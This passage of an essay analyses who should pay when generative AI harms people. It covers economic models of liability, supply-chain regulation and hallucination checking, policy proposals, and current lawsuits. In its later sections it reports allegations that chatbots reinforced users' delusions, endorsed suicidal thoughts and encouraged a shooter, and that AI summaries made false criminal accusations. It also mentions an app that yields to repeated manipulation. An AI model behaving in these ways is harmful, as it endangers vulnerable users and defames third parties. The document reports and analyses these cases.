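Some sales of AI come close to meeting all three conditions. When a bank buys a customer chatbot, the contract can specify who pays if the bot quotes a wrong interest rate, a few lawyers can negotiate it, and the bank can test the bot first. The developer will charge more if it accepts the liability, while the bank will ask for a discount or a more accurate bot if it accepts the liability instead. Either way, the developer has the same reason to fix any error that costs less to fix than to leave.

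### Where the conditions fail

Bargaining over spam isn't worth the effort, because a recipient would have to find the operator of a botnet and negotiate over a message that takes two seconds to delete. Email postage would have replaced the negotiation with a fixed price, but it was never widely adopted.

The curl maintainers mainly lack information, because they can learn which reports are false only by checking them. They also can't realistically bargain with thousands of strangers, but they can bargain with Anthropic because curl can leave its programme. Stenberg's threat to leave gives the company a reason to send better findings, much as the farmer's offer gives the rancher a reason to keep fewer cattle.

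Tia Evans had a contract with the shop that sold her the robes, but the video misled her about what she was buying. Meta and its advertisers, though, could bargain easily. Meta's reported surcharge on suspicious advertisers worked like a price on the risk of fraud, except that Meta kept the money and the shoppers who bore the risk had no part in the deal.

All three conditions fail for the victim of a sexual deepfake. She can't know whom to bargain with, and her rights against the toolmaker depend on where she lives. Paying people to leave her alone would also make things worse. Coase considered a rancher who threatens to enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, and treated this as a bargaining tactic before the two neighbours settle. But a girl who paid one classmate not to make a fake nude from her photograph would give all the others a reason to ask for money.

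### A price of 10 and a harm of 3

A small calculation illustrates what is at stake. Suppose that competing developers sell access to a model at 10 per unit, which just covers their costs, and that each unit of use causes an average harm of 3. Users buy

Q = 20 − P

units, where P is everything a unit costs them, including any harm they suffer themselves.

If the harm falls on users who have no legal claim, they pay 10 per unit and bear 3 in harm. If they can claim from the developer, the developer raises its price to 13 and pays back an average of 3 per unit. The total per unit, P, is 13 either way, and users buy 7 units. A deployer between the developer and the users doesn't change this, because it adds any liability it bears to its own price.

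If the harm falls on strangers and nobody is liable, P stays at 10 and users buy 10 units. The last three units are worth between 10 and 13 each to the users but cost society 13 each. The loss is a triangle with a base of 3 and a height of 3:

½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5

Suppose a developer can cut the harm per unit from 3 to 1 by spending 1 more on a safeguard, which raises the price from 10 to 11. Users who bear the harm themselves prefer the safer product because their total cost falls from 13 to 12, so a developer that leaves out the safeguard loses them to a competitor. A developer that has to pay for the harm also adopts the safeguard, because it saves 2 by spending 1. If strangers bear the harm and nobody is liable, the safeguard raises the price without benefiting customers, so no developer adopts it.

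| Who bears the harm | Safeguard | Full price to users | Units used | Total harm | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the contract chain | Does not exist | 13 | 7 | 21 | 24.5 |
| Strangers, with nobody liable | Does not exist, or developers ignore it | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Someone in the contract chain | Developers adopt it | 12 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Strangers, with nobody liable | The law requires it | 11 | 9 | 9 | 31.5 |

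Once the safeguard exists, society's loss from the absence of liability rises from 4.5 to 12. Nearly all of that loss comes from the missing safeguard rather than from excessive use, so a law requiring the safeguard would recover 11.5 of the 12. But lawmakers would have to know about the safeguard, whereas a liable developer has a reason to look for one.

Partial liability may not be enough. In this example, the developer adopts the safeguard only if it expects to bear more than half of the losses. If it expects to bear 40%, it raises its price by 1.2 and leaves the harm at 3.

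Who is liable can also matter when the harm falls only on the customer. A man who thinks a chatbot's medical mistakes will cost him 0.5 on average won't pay 1 for a safer one, even if the true figure is 3. If he can claim compensation from the developer, the developer has its own reason to make the chatbot safer, even if he underestimates the risk.

### When the user should pay, and when the maker should

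Strangers could also claim from the user, who is often more to blame than the developer. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyses the choice between holding the maker or the user liable, for products such as guns and lawnmowers. In their model, the chance of an injury depends on what the maker spends on safety and how carefully the buyer uses the product. Makers compete, and buyers can see how safe each product is.

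If buyers can pay for all the damage they do, holding them alone liable is enough. They take proper care, pay extra for any safety feature that saves them more than it costs, and buy only as much as is worth the full cost. A hospital that had to compensate its patients for every AI error would demand a safer model, and a developer would supply it without being sued.

Buyers who can't pay for the full harm have much less incentive to buy a safeguard. Suppose the harm of 3 per unit comes from a 1% chance of a loss of 300, and the user owns only 60. He stands to lose 0.6 per unit on average. The safeguard would reduce that to 0.2, saving him 0.4, so he won't pay 1 for it.

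Hay and Spier recommend that the buyer pay for harm first, up to the value of his assets, and that the maker cover the rest. In the example, the maker expects to pay 2.4 per unit without the safeguard and 0.8 with it, so it adopts the safeguard. The price rises to 11.8, and the buyer's own expected payment of 0.2 brings the full cost to 12. The buyer still takes too little care because he has little to lose. But only he controls how he uses the product, and paying first gives him at least some reason to be careful.

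Applied to AI, this rule would let Evans claim from the vanished robe seller and then from whoever supplied the tool that made his video. The model leaves out the cost of the legal system and assumes that every victim is compensated automatically, so it can't show whether such claims would be worth bringing. Hay and Spier also leave open how far liability should extend. They mention the Oklahoma City bomber, who used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, and ask whether all three suppliers should pay. Harry Chang's supplement advertisement raises a similar question, because he made it with four tools.

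### Honest buyers who leave

Requiring the maker to cover harm that buyers can't pay for can also backfire. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only buyers are liable and none can pay, the price is $10 and everybody buys. If the maker has to cover the harm, the price must rise by the average harm of $3. At $13 the 99 harmless buyers leave, so the price goes to $310 and only the harmful buyer remains. The total net benefit drops from about $296 to one cent.

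The opposite happens when the harmful buyers care more about price. A higher price then drives them out first, so making the maker liable works better than leaving liability with buyers.

Only some AI customers are sensitive to price. Even a tiny charge would have put Storm's spammers out of business, and the same probably applies to people who upload thousands of AI songs in the hope that one succeeds. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars with one cloned voice, or a man who wants a nude picture of a colleague, would barely notice if the price doubled, though a student might. A rule that works only by raising the price is therefore a reasonable response to bulk slop but a poor one to targeted abuse.

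The example also assumes that makers can't tell harmful buyers from harmless ones. A developer that runs the model on its own servers often can, at least after a few suspicious requests. It can then close the offending account and keep its price the same for everyone else. But the developer of an open-weight model, like a gun manufacturer, loses control of the product once somebody has it. It also usually charges nothing for the download, so it has no price to raise.

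Buyers also differ in wealth, and a maker that has to cover shortfalls wants to charge poorer buyers more. If it can't tell who is poor, poorer buyers choose whatever it offers the rich. In Hay and Spier's model, competing makers solve this by selling solvent buyers a product with more safety features than they need, at a price that deters the poorer ones. Hay and Spier conclude that liability on buyers alone is better when few of them are unable to pay, and that the maker should cover the shortfall when many are. This suggests leaving liability with the customer when a developer sells to large companies, and making the developer share it when it sells to anonymous subscribers.

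The effect of liability also depends on competition. In the earlier example, competing developers pass the entire harm of 3 per unit on to users. A single seller facing the same demand would raise its price from 15 to 16.5 if made liable, absorbing half the cost. But it already sells too little, and without a safeguard, liability would cut its sales from 5 units to 3.5 and the net benefit from 22.5 to about 18.4. With the safeguard available, it would sell 4 units and the net benefit would rise to 24. Making a developer with market power liable therefore helps only if it responds by preventing harm.

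### Rules for deployers only

Most deployers can pay for at least part of the damage they cause, and they have a contract with the developer. Coase's argument should therefore apply well to the two of them, and it should hardly matter which one the law holds liable. Two mathematical models of the AI supply chain give conflicting results on whether that is true.

In the first, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a developer and a deployer first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to a safety level β₀, and the deployer raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's costs grow with the square of what it adds:

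developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ are the two firms' cost levels. In the simplest case r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm then adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.50.

Suppose the law now requires the deployer to bring safety to 0.49 and places no requirement on the developer. With the same equal split, the developer's best response is to add nothing, which loses it 0.005 in revenue but saves it 0.0625 in costs. The deployer has to reach 0.49 alone. It makes almost no profit, but that is still better than quitting. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the law. A weaker requirement of 0.4 would do more damage, because safety would fall to 0.4.

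Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate after they learn of the rule. The developer's share of the revenue then rises from 50% to about 88%, the developer still does some of the work, and safety again ends at 0.49. They prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some requirement just below the safety level they would choose without regulation reduces safety. A requirement above that level can't reduce safety, though a very strict one could make the firms give up the product.

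Requirements on both firms can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would like to promise each other this much effort, and the law makes that promise credible. Without it, the deployer would break the promise once the developer had done its part, because adding just 0.25 would then be more profitable.

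The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, and news coverage made the result sound broader than it is. The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, omits that the finding concerns weak rules on deployers alone, though the article explains this. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer compares such rules to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

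### Why a second model finds no such effect

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that sells an AI system to several competing deployers. Accidents cost the deployers money through fines or lost reputation, and both sides can make accidents rarer by training the system on more safety data. The developer trains it first and negotiates a fee with each deployer, and the deployers then add their own training. In this model, a weak rule on deployers changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces either side's safety investment, although it can make the technology too expensive to use.

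The two models differ in how a deployer responds when it receives a safer product. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same 0.25 of safety whatever it receives, so the customer gets the full benefit of the developer's effort. A legal minimum instead gives the deployer a fixed target, which the developer can leave it to reach alone. Tsoy's deployers have a target even without a legal minimum, because they add to the developer's training until more data would cost more than the accidents it prevents. The developer can therefore already leave work to them, and a legal minimum below their target gives it no new opportunity to do so.

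The models also differ in how the developer is paid. With a revenue share agreed in advance, a developer loses nothing by leaving its partner with higher costs. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the developer's training, so a developer that saves its customers money can charge them for it. Tsoy attributes the different results to the cost functions and to the treatment of competition and bargaining. The topping-up alone seems enough to explain them, because a deployer with a target above the legal minimum has no reason to react to the minimum.

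Real deployers probably act partly like the deployer in the first paper, running the same set of tests on every model, and partly like those in the second, testing until the error rate is low enough. Neither paper uses data from actual firms. Laufer writes that his model does not measure any existing law. Tsoy assumes that deployers are identical and enforcement is perfect, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

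### Liability that moves through the fee

Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest too little in safety even though its customers want it. One round of training by the developer benefits every deployer, but the developer receives only part of what they save. If it can negotiate half of the savings under a subscription fee, and its data lose value when they transfer to the deployers' tasks, with a transfer exponent of 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the deployers make up the shortfall, the final products are just as safe, but each deployer pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. The deployers would be willing to pay the developer more for that work if they could agree to do so together.

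An appendix to the same paper contains a modern version of the cattle example. If the law shifts part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and everyone's investment and profits stay the same. This pass-through depends on the two sides negotiating both the fee and the deployer's own safety work.

By contrast, if victims who previously got nothing can now claim from the developer, this new liability raises the two firms' total accident costs, and they usually invest more in safety. But when most of the cost comes from accidents that no amount of training would prevent, the extra liability mainly makes the business smaller and less profitable, which can reduce investment.

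In both models, somebody in the contract chain loses money when a product is unsafe. The subject of a deepfake is outside that chain, and the customers of a nudification site don't pay more for a tool that refuses requests. When safety brings in no revenue, the equations of Laufer and colleagues give a safety level of zero without regulation. The developer then has no safety effort to withdraw, so even a weak rule on deployers can't reduce safety. Tsoy's deployers would also have a safety target of zero if accidents cost them nothing, and any binding rule would raise it. The warning about weak rules therefore applies mainly to products whose buyers already pay for accuracy, such as software that summarises doctors' notes.

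## Which party can prevent the harm most cheaply

If victims and developers can't bargain, they can't correct a law that makes the wrong party pay, so lawmakers and courts need a good way to choose who pays. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed one in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Lawmakers should therefore hold the cheapest cost avoider responsible, meaning the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

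In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Posner (2005) criticises much of the book but thinks that asking who can prevent harm most cheaply is a useful way to begin thinking about legal rules. Calabresi also counted the cost of running the legal system, so a party that is slightly worse at prevention may still be the better one to hold liable if victims can find and sue it more easily.

People often disagree about who the cheapest cost avoider is when AI causes harm. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine a system that gives plausible but false medical information to a user who relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Even if everyone agreed on what each step would cost, it might be wrong to choose only one of the four parties.

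### A filter and a detector

Suppose a developer can install a filter that costs 2 and stops 60% of a harm, while a platform can install a detector that costs 5 and stops 80%. If both are in place, the detector catches 80% of whatever gets past the filter. If the harm would be H without any prevention, the total cost, including the harm that remains, is

filter only: 2 + 0.4H

detector only: 5 + 0.2H

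both: 7 + 0.08H

| Harm without prevention | Neither | Filter only | Detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 14 | 11 | 9.4 |

The filter prevents each unit of harm more cheaply than the detector, whether the harm is 10 or 30. When the harm is 10, it is best to use the filter alone. When the harm is 30, the total cost is 14 with the filter alone and 9.4 with both, because the filter lets through a harm of 12 and the detector removes 9.6 of that for 5. The best division of the work therefore depends on how large the harm is, and the cheapest cost avoider should not always do all the prevention.

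A developer liable for the whole harm of 30 would gain by paying the platform to run the detector, if the two could agree on a price. If they couldn't, a court could reach the same result by holding each negligent for leaving out its own safeguard. But the court would need to know the costs and success rates, which even the companies may not know.

The cheapest option also depends on how many platforms there are and how the harm is divided among them. If the harm of 30 falls equally on three platforms and each needs its own detector, the filter and three detectors together cost 19.4, while the filter alone costs 14. If one large platform suffers 18 of the 30 and three small ones suffer 4 each, the cheapest option is the filter plus a detector at the large platform, for a total of about 13.2. The small platforms then depend on the developer, much as Clarkesworld's editors would have in 2023,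 when Google could already afford its own spam filters. If the three equal platforms could share one detector, as music services can by licensing Deezer's, the total would fall back to 9.4.

When there are several developers and one platform, the platform can be the cheaper place to prevent the harm. If users can get the same harmful output from any of three models, all three need a filter. The filters alone cost 18 in total, against 11 for a single detector at the platform. Real markets have many models and many platforms, so neither side is always the cheaper place to act. Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, applied Calabresi's test to harmful posts on social media and concluded that parties other than the platforms should take on a significant share of the work.

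### Taking care and doing less

A filter makes each use of a model safer, but people can also reduce harm by using the model less. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) illustrates this with taxis. Even careful taxi drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so fares don't cover them and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers must pay for the accidents, so fares rise by the expected cost and people take fewer rides.

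The same applies to the earlier example of a model that harms strangers, where a safeguard cut the harm per unit from 3 to 1. Negligence gives the same result there as a law requiring the safeguard. Strict liability also makes the price cover the remaining harm of 1, which leaves society better off by another 0.5. With the demand in that example, this extra gain is half the square of the remaining harm per unit, so a safeguard that left a harm of 2.5 would make it about 3.1. Negligence therefore works nearly as well as strict liability when safeguards remove most of the harm, but much worse when they don't.

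Accurate bug reports are an extreme case. A company that sends curl a correct and well-written report has taken reasonable care, yet someone still has to spend hours on it. A limit on the number of reports or a charge for each one would reduce those hours, but a negligence rule would not.

Victims can also reduce harm by doing less of what exposes them to it, as when pedestrians walk fewer miles or people post fewer photos. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm gives both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, because each side would need to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers then have to decide whose activity it is more important to reduce. For sexual deepfakes the choice is easy, since hardly anyone would want girls to stay out of the school yearbook so that a company can sell more AI-generated images.

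Calabresi called the negligence system "absurd", but Posner objects that Calabresi offered no replacement and never studied how it worked in practice. Posner cites later research finding that negligence liability reduced accidents, including car accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. He also warns that compensation can make victims less careful, which may be how workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault, may have increased the injury rate.

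### When the person using the answer can check it

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse harms that a careful professional could catch. In their mathematical model, an operator, such as an architect or a doctor, uses AI to decide whether to go ahead with something risky. An architect who builds a design gains V from it. With probability q the design is flawed, in which case it causes harm H to other people and he loses d in reputation.

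The AI rates the design as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy, p, is the chance that the rating rests on correct information. Otherwise the AI is hallucinating, and its rating is no better than a coin toss. The rating is therefore right with probability

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

The architect can pay k to check the AI's work, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. Everyone knows the basic accuracy of current technology, p₀, but only the developer knows how much it has spent improving its own system.

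If an architect is liable for harm caused by following an AI's advice, he bears all the consequences of his decision, so he checks the advice whenever checking is worth the cost. If the developer is liable, the architect has less reason to check, because the developer pays for the harm.

Operator liability removes the developer's reason to make the AI more accurate. Customers can't see how accurate a particular system is, so they pay based on the accuracy they expect, and a developer that spent more on accuracy couldn't charge more. Shavell describes the same problem with restaurants. Diners may know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but if they can't tell which kitchens are clean, a clean restaurant can't charge more and has no reason to stay clean. A developer that has to pay for the harm has a reason to improve its system, though it still invests less than would be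 ideal because it ignores some of the benefit to the operator.

Operator liability can therefore be better only if it leads the operator to check. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a project worth 4, a 30% chance of a flaw, a harm of 20 and a reputational loss of 4. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas then give the following results.

| Basic accuracy, p₀ | If the operator is liable | Net benefit | If the developer is liable | Net benefit |
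|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | He checks | 1.12 | It raises accuracy to 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | He checks | 2.04 | It raises accuracy to 0.89 | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | He doesn't check | 2.36 | It raises accuracy to 0.98 | 2.60 |

In this example, the operator never checks the AI's output when the developer is liable. At an accuracy of 0.5, operator liability is better because the operator's checking is worth more than the developer's improvements. Developer liability becomes better at about 0.65, because fewer hallucinations remain for the operator to catch. Above about 0.89, the operator wouldn't check even if he were liable, so operator liability produces neither checking nor investment. The best rule can therefore change from operator to developer liability as models improve. The turning point depends on the example's values, which don't come from any real profession.

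Some other results are less intuitive. A doctor with a lot of reputation to lose might refuse to use an AI system because its developer is liable. She knows that she won't bother to check the system's answers in that case, and she worries about her reputation if one is wrong. An operator who becomes better at checking can end up with a less accurate system, because the developer relies on him to catch mistakes. In Laufer and colleagues' model of the supply chain, developers similarly left safety work to a regulated deployer.

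If customers could see how accurate each system was, operator liability would be enough, as it is for solvent buyers in Hay and Spier's model. Trustworthy public testing would therefore weaken the case for holding developers liable when their customers' mistakes harm third parties. A developer can also volunteer to pay, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise commits the company to preventing infringement.

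Another option is to make the developer liable only if the operator checked the AI's output. This encourages checking but can lead to too much of it, since some operators would check only to avoid liability. Courts would also need proof that the operator checked, and sometimes proof of what the operator found. Splitting the liability gives each party part of the incentive it would have if it were solely liable.

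The model assumes that there is only one developer, that both sides can pay for all the harm, and that the operator loses something when others are harmed. But a man who orders a fake nude of a colleague gets what he wanted, so he has no reason to check the output.

### The case for making developers pay

In 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. He argued that different liability rules in each state would slow innovation and hurt small developers. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, while norms for AI were still forming. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the ban could replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

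The general argument for developer liability is that developers know their models best, one fix protects everybody, developers can afford to pay, and they profit from the models' use. All four claims can be disputed.

The claim about knowledge is strongest for unpredictable failures such as hallucinations, which Curl and Rozenshtein think developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent. It is weaker when the harm depends on what the user is doing. In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when users break securities law with their tools, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent it. A brokerage has its own compliance staff, and Solowey argues that even an amateur investor can get legal advice on one specific plan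 more cheaply than a developer can guard against every possible violation.

This argument doesn't apply to harms that are obvious from the output. A developer can recognise child sexual abuse material without knowing a customer's plans. For such material, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest making everyone in the production chain liable.

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of lawsuits will also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of the most advanced models. Society depends on developers to find those risks, so he considers liability alone inadequate and wants regulation before harm occurs.

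### One fix for everybody

Correcting a base model looks like a cheap way for the developer to prevent harm because the correction reaches every product that uses the model, but it also affects every honest customer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) emphasises this drawback in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter liability for them, but it concedes that developers can change a model's design and users can't. It describes an app that refuses illegal requests by default but gives in to repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might have to make the app refuse whole subjects or give everyone vaguer answers.

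If these losses to honest users raised the filter's cost from 2 to 4, the detector alone would be the best choice in both rows of the earlier table. Detectors also make mistakes, so the detector's cost should include the losses to honest musicians and video makers whose work it blocks.

a16z also argues that the US Constitution probably protects AI outputs as speech, and that liability would lead companies to censor lawful speech. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that allowed a harmful picture might have to pay damages, while one that refused a satirist's cartoon would usually lose very little. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because they might discourage parody. The concern is much weaker for a narrow duty to refuse fake nudes of real people.

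Users might also switch to open-weight models, as phishers can. If half the harm that the filter stops reappeared this way, the filter would stop only 30%. With a harm of 10, the filter alone would then cost 9 and the detector alone 7. The detector can catch items from any model whose output it recognises. a16z adds that developers facing liability for misuse would be less likely to release open-source models, which would reduce competition. Fewer releases would also reduce misuse, but models already downloaded would remain available.

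### Who can afford to pay

Fraudsters and teenagers can rarely pay for the harm they cause, while a large AI company usually can. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested mock jurors and found that blame tended to shift from the AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the company that deployed the system. The study therefore proposes joint and several liability for careless deployers and users, which would let a victim collect the full award from either.

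Suppose a court awards a victim 300 and finds the user 70% at fault and the company 30%, but the user has only 60. If each pays only for its own share, which is the rule a16z wants, the company pays 90 and the victim receives 150. Under joint and several liability, the company pays 240 and the victim receives the full 300. Joint and several liability applies only if the company was also careless, and the experiment suggests that jurors are unlikely to invent a fault just to get the victim paid.

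Solowey objects that regulators and private claimants would go after AI providers because the providers are prominent and seem able to pay, even when users are directly responsible. A company's ability to pay doesn't show that it could have prevented the harm. But a user who can't pay has little to lose from being held liable, as in Hay and Spier's model, so only the company has a strong financial reason to prevent similar harm.

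### Who profits

It seems fair that a company that earns money from a product should pay for the harm the product does, and Shavell's taxi fares give an economic reason. But developers receive only part of the value their models create. If they paid for all the harm while users and the public kept most of the benefit, some useful products would disappear. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Solowey quotes, thinks full liability for every kind of output would probably bankrupt AI providers.

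Whether liability would make developers withdraw a product depends on how much harm courts traced to them and how much more customers would pay. If customers wouldn't pay a price that covered the harm, society might be better off without the product, unless it also benefits many people who don't pay for it. A free model that thousands of researchers use could well have such benefits, but a paid nudification app does not.

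Liability is also harder on small companies, because many start-ups have no lawyer on staff and a long lawsuit takes up the founders' time. a16z warns of a "liability cartel" in which only large companies could afford the legal risk. It proposes caps on damages, a deadline for bringing claims and ways to dismiss weak cases early. But small companies are also the least likely to be able to pay damages, so protecting them would leave more victims without compensation, and exempting every small developer would also exempt many nudification sites.

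### Users first, or contracts

a16z's main proposal is a presumption that the user is liable for outputs he prompted, unless the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product to do wrong. The proposal has an economic argument behind it, which the LessWrong post *principles for product liability with application to ai* explains. It costs a user almost nothing not to act on his own malice, while a developer has to design against an opponent who can adapt to each new safeguard.

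On this reasoning, the fraudster is the cheapest cost avoider for every deliberate fraud, which is true but only useful if someone can catch him. A fraudster who steals 300 and has a 2% chance of having to repay it will repay 6 on average. a16z wants to give enforcement agencies more money and expertise, which would raise that chance, though probably not by much for offenders abroad.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests compromises in which a developer that submitted to a regulator or followed industry best practice could receive protection from lawsuits. He believes limited liability helped American software grow, and points out that some supporters of wider liability are trial lawyers, who would get more business from it. But he also asks whether users should bear every risk, and what should happen when someone who had no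 part in the transaction loses money because of an AI error.

His more ambitious proposal is to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use of an AI agent. A florist would get generous protection from the developer, and a hospital would get less because its risks are greater. The contracts could include compensation for third parties, and developers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

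For the florist and the developer, this is close to Coase's bargain, with AI reducing the cost of negotiating. A commenter objects that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. Under Ball's proposal, that person could lose the right to sue because of an agreement she never saw, between two parties who would both save money by promising her as little as possible. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, and the injured person's protection would depend almost entirely on those.

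## What developers can be held liable for today

No US or EU statute was written to settle who pays when a generative model harms a stranger, so claimants rely on older law, most of which developed around cars, newspapers and dishonest shops. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, thinks existing product and consumer law can handle many of these claims, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Existing law works better for people with a physical injury or a damaged reputation than for people who have lost only time.

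### Injuries: product liability and negligence

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury. In design cases, many American courts also require evidence of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, which makes the claim resemble one for negligence.

It was long doubtful whether text could be a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guide, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge ruled on a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The judge let the claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas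 it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed that distinction.

The largest group of pending cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that lawyers filed four more suits on October 14 and expect them to join the group.

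Most of these plaintiffs are users or their relatives, but one pair of cases also involves a victim who was not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT, his family alleges, reinforced his delusions. On April 13 a federal judge let the suit for his estate continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the family's separate suit for the mother, in a state court, was no reason to dismiss this one. The state suit may show whether a chatbot's maker can be liable to a user's victim.

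A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link, and a loss that the law compensates. The duty is hard to establish when the harm comes from a user's crime. A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

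By warning so often about their own technology, developers may have made it easier to prove that harm was foreseeable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to respond by pressing for less candour, as Ramakrishnan feared. Developers can reply that the warnings show they took the dangers seriously.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show a fault in the testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. They may not always need to see inside the model to do this, since a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, as the law professor Anat Lior points out. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that an AI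 agent harms outsiders. As with Shavell's careful taxi drivers, the victims would then bear the losses from the remaining accidents.

For spam, bug reports and moderation, the type of loss is a bigger obstacle to liability than proving fault. American negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss. If a careless captain hits a bridge and closes it, the bridge's owner can claim for the repairs, but the shops that lose customers usually get nothing. Deezer and curl's maintainers are like the shops, because AI output takes up their time and money without injuring anyone or damaging anything they own.

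### False statements about strangers

Defamation law works better for people who have no contract with the developer, because it doesn't require one. In the United States, plaintiffs must show that a false statement of fact about them reached someone else and that the speaker was at least negligent. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

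In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, without a trial, in an early case of this kind. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found that this was untrue and published nothing. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would take the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work on reducing hallucinations showed it was not negligent. On this reasoning, a developer can protect itself by making the model more accurate or, much more cheaply, by adding a warning.

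On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard accused him of sexual assault. He also claims, based on the chatbot's own statements, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. The judge thought it too early to rule out that an AI tool can examine its own programming. Language models make up explanations of themselves as readily as they make up other things, so this evidence may not hold up under scrutiny. The court has not yet decided whether Google is liable.

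In Germany, a regional court in Munich went further in a ruling on May 28, 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had said that a publishing house and its subsidiary ran scams. The search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name, and the summary then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), the model had mixed in information about other companies, and the law firm's article that it listed as a source did not mention the publisher.

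The judges rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. They treated the summary's claims as Google's own because the summary had its own wording and structure, some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google controls the model. Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have looked it up, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page. They added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every link behind it.

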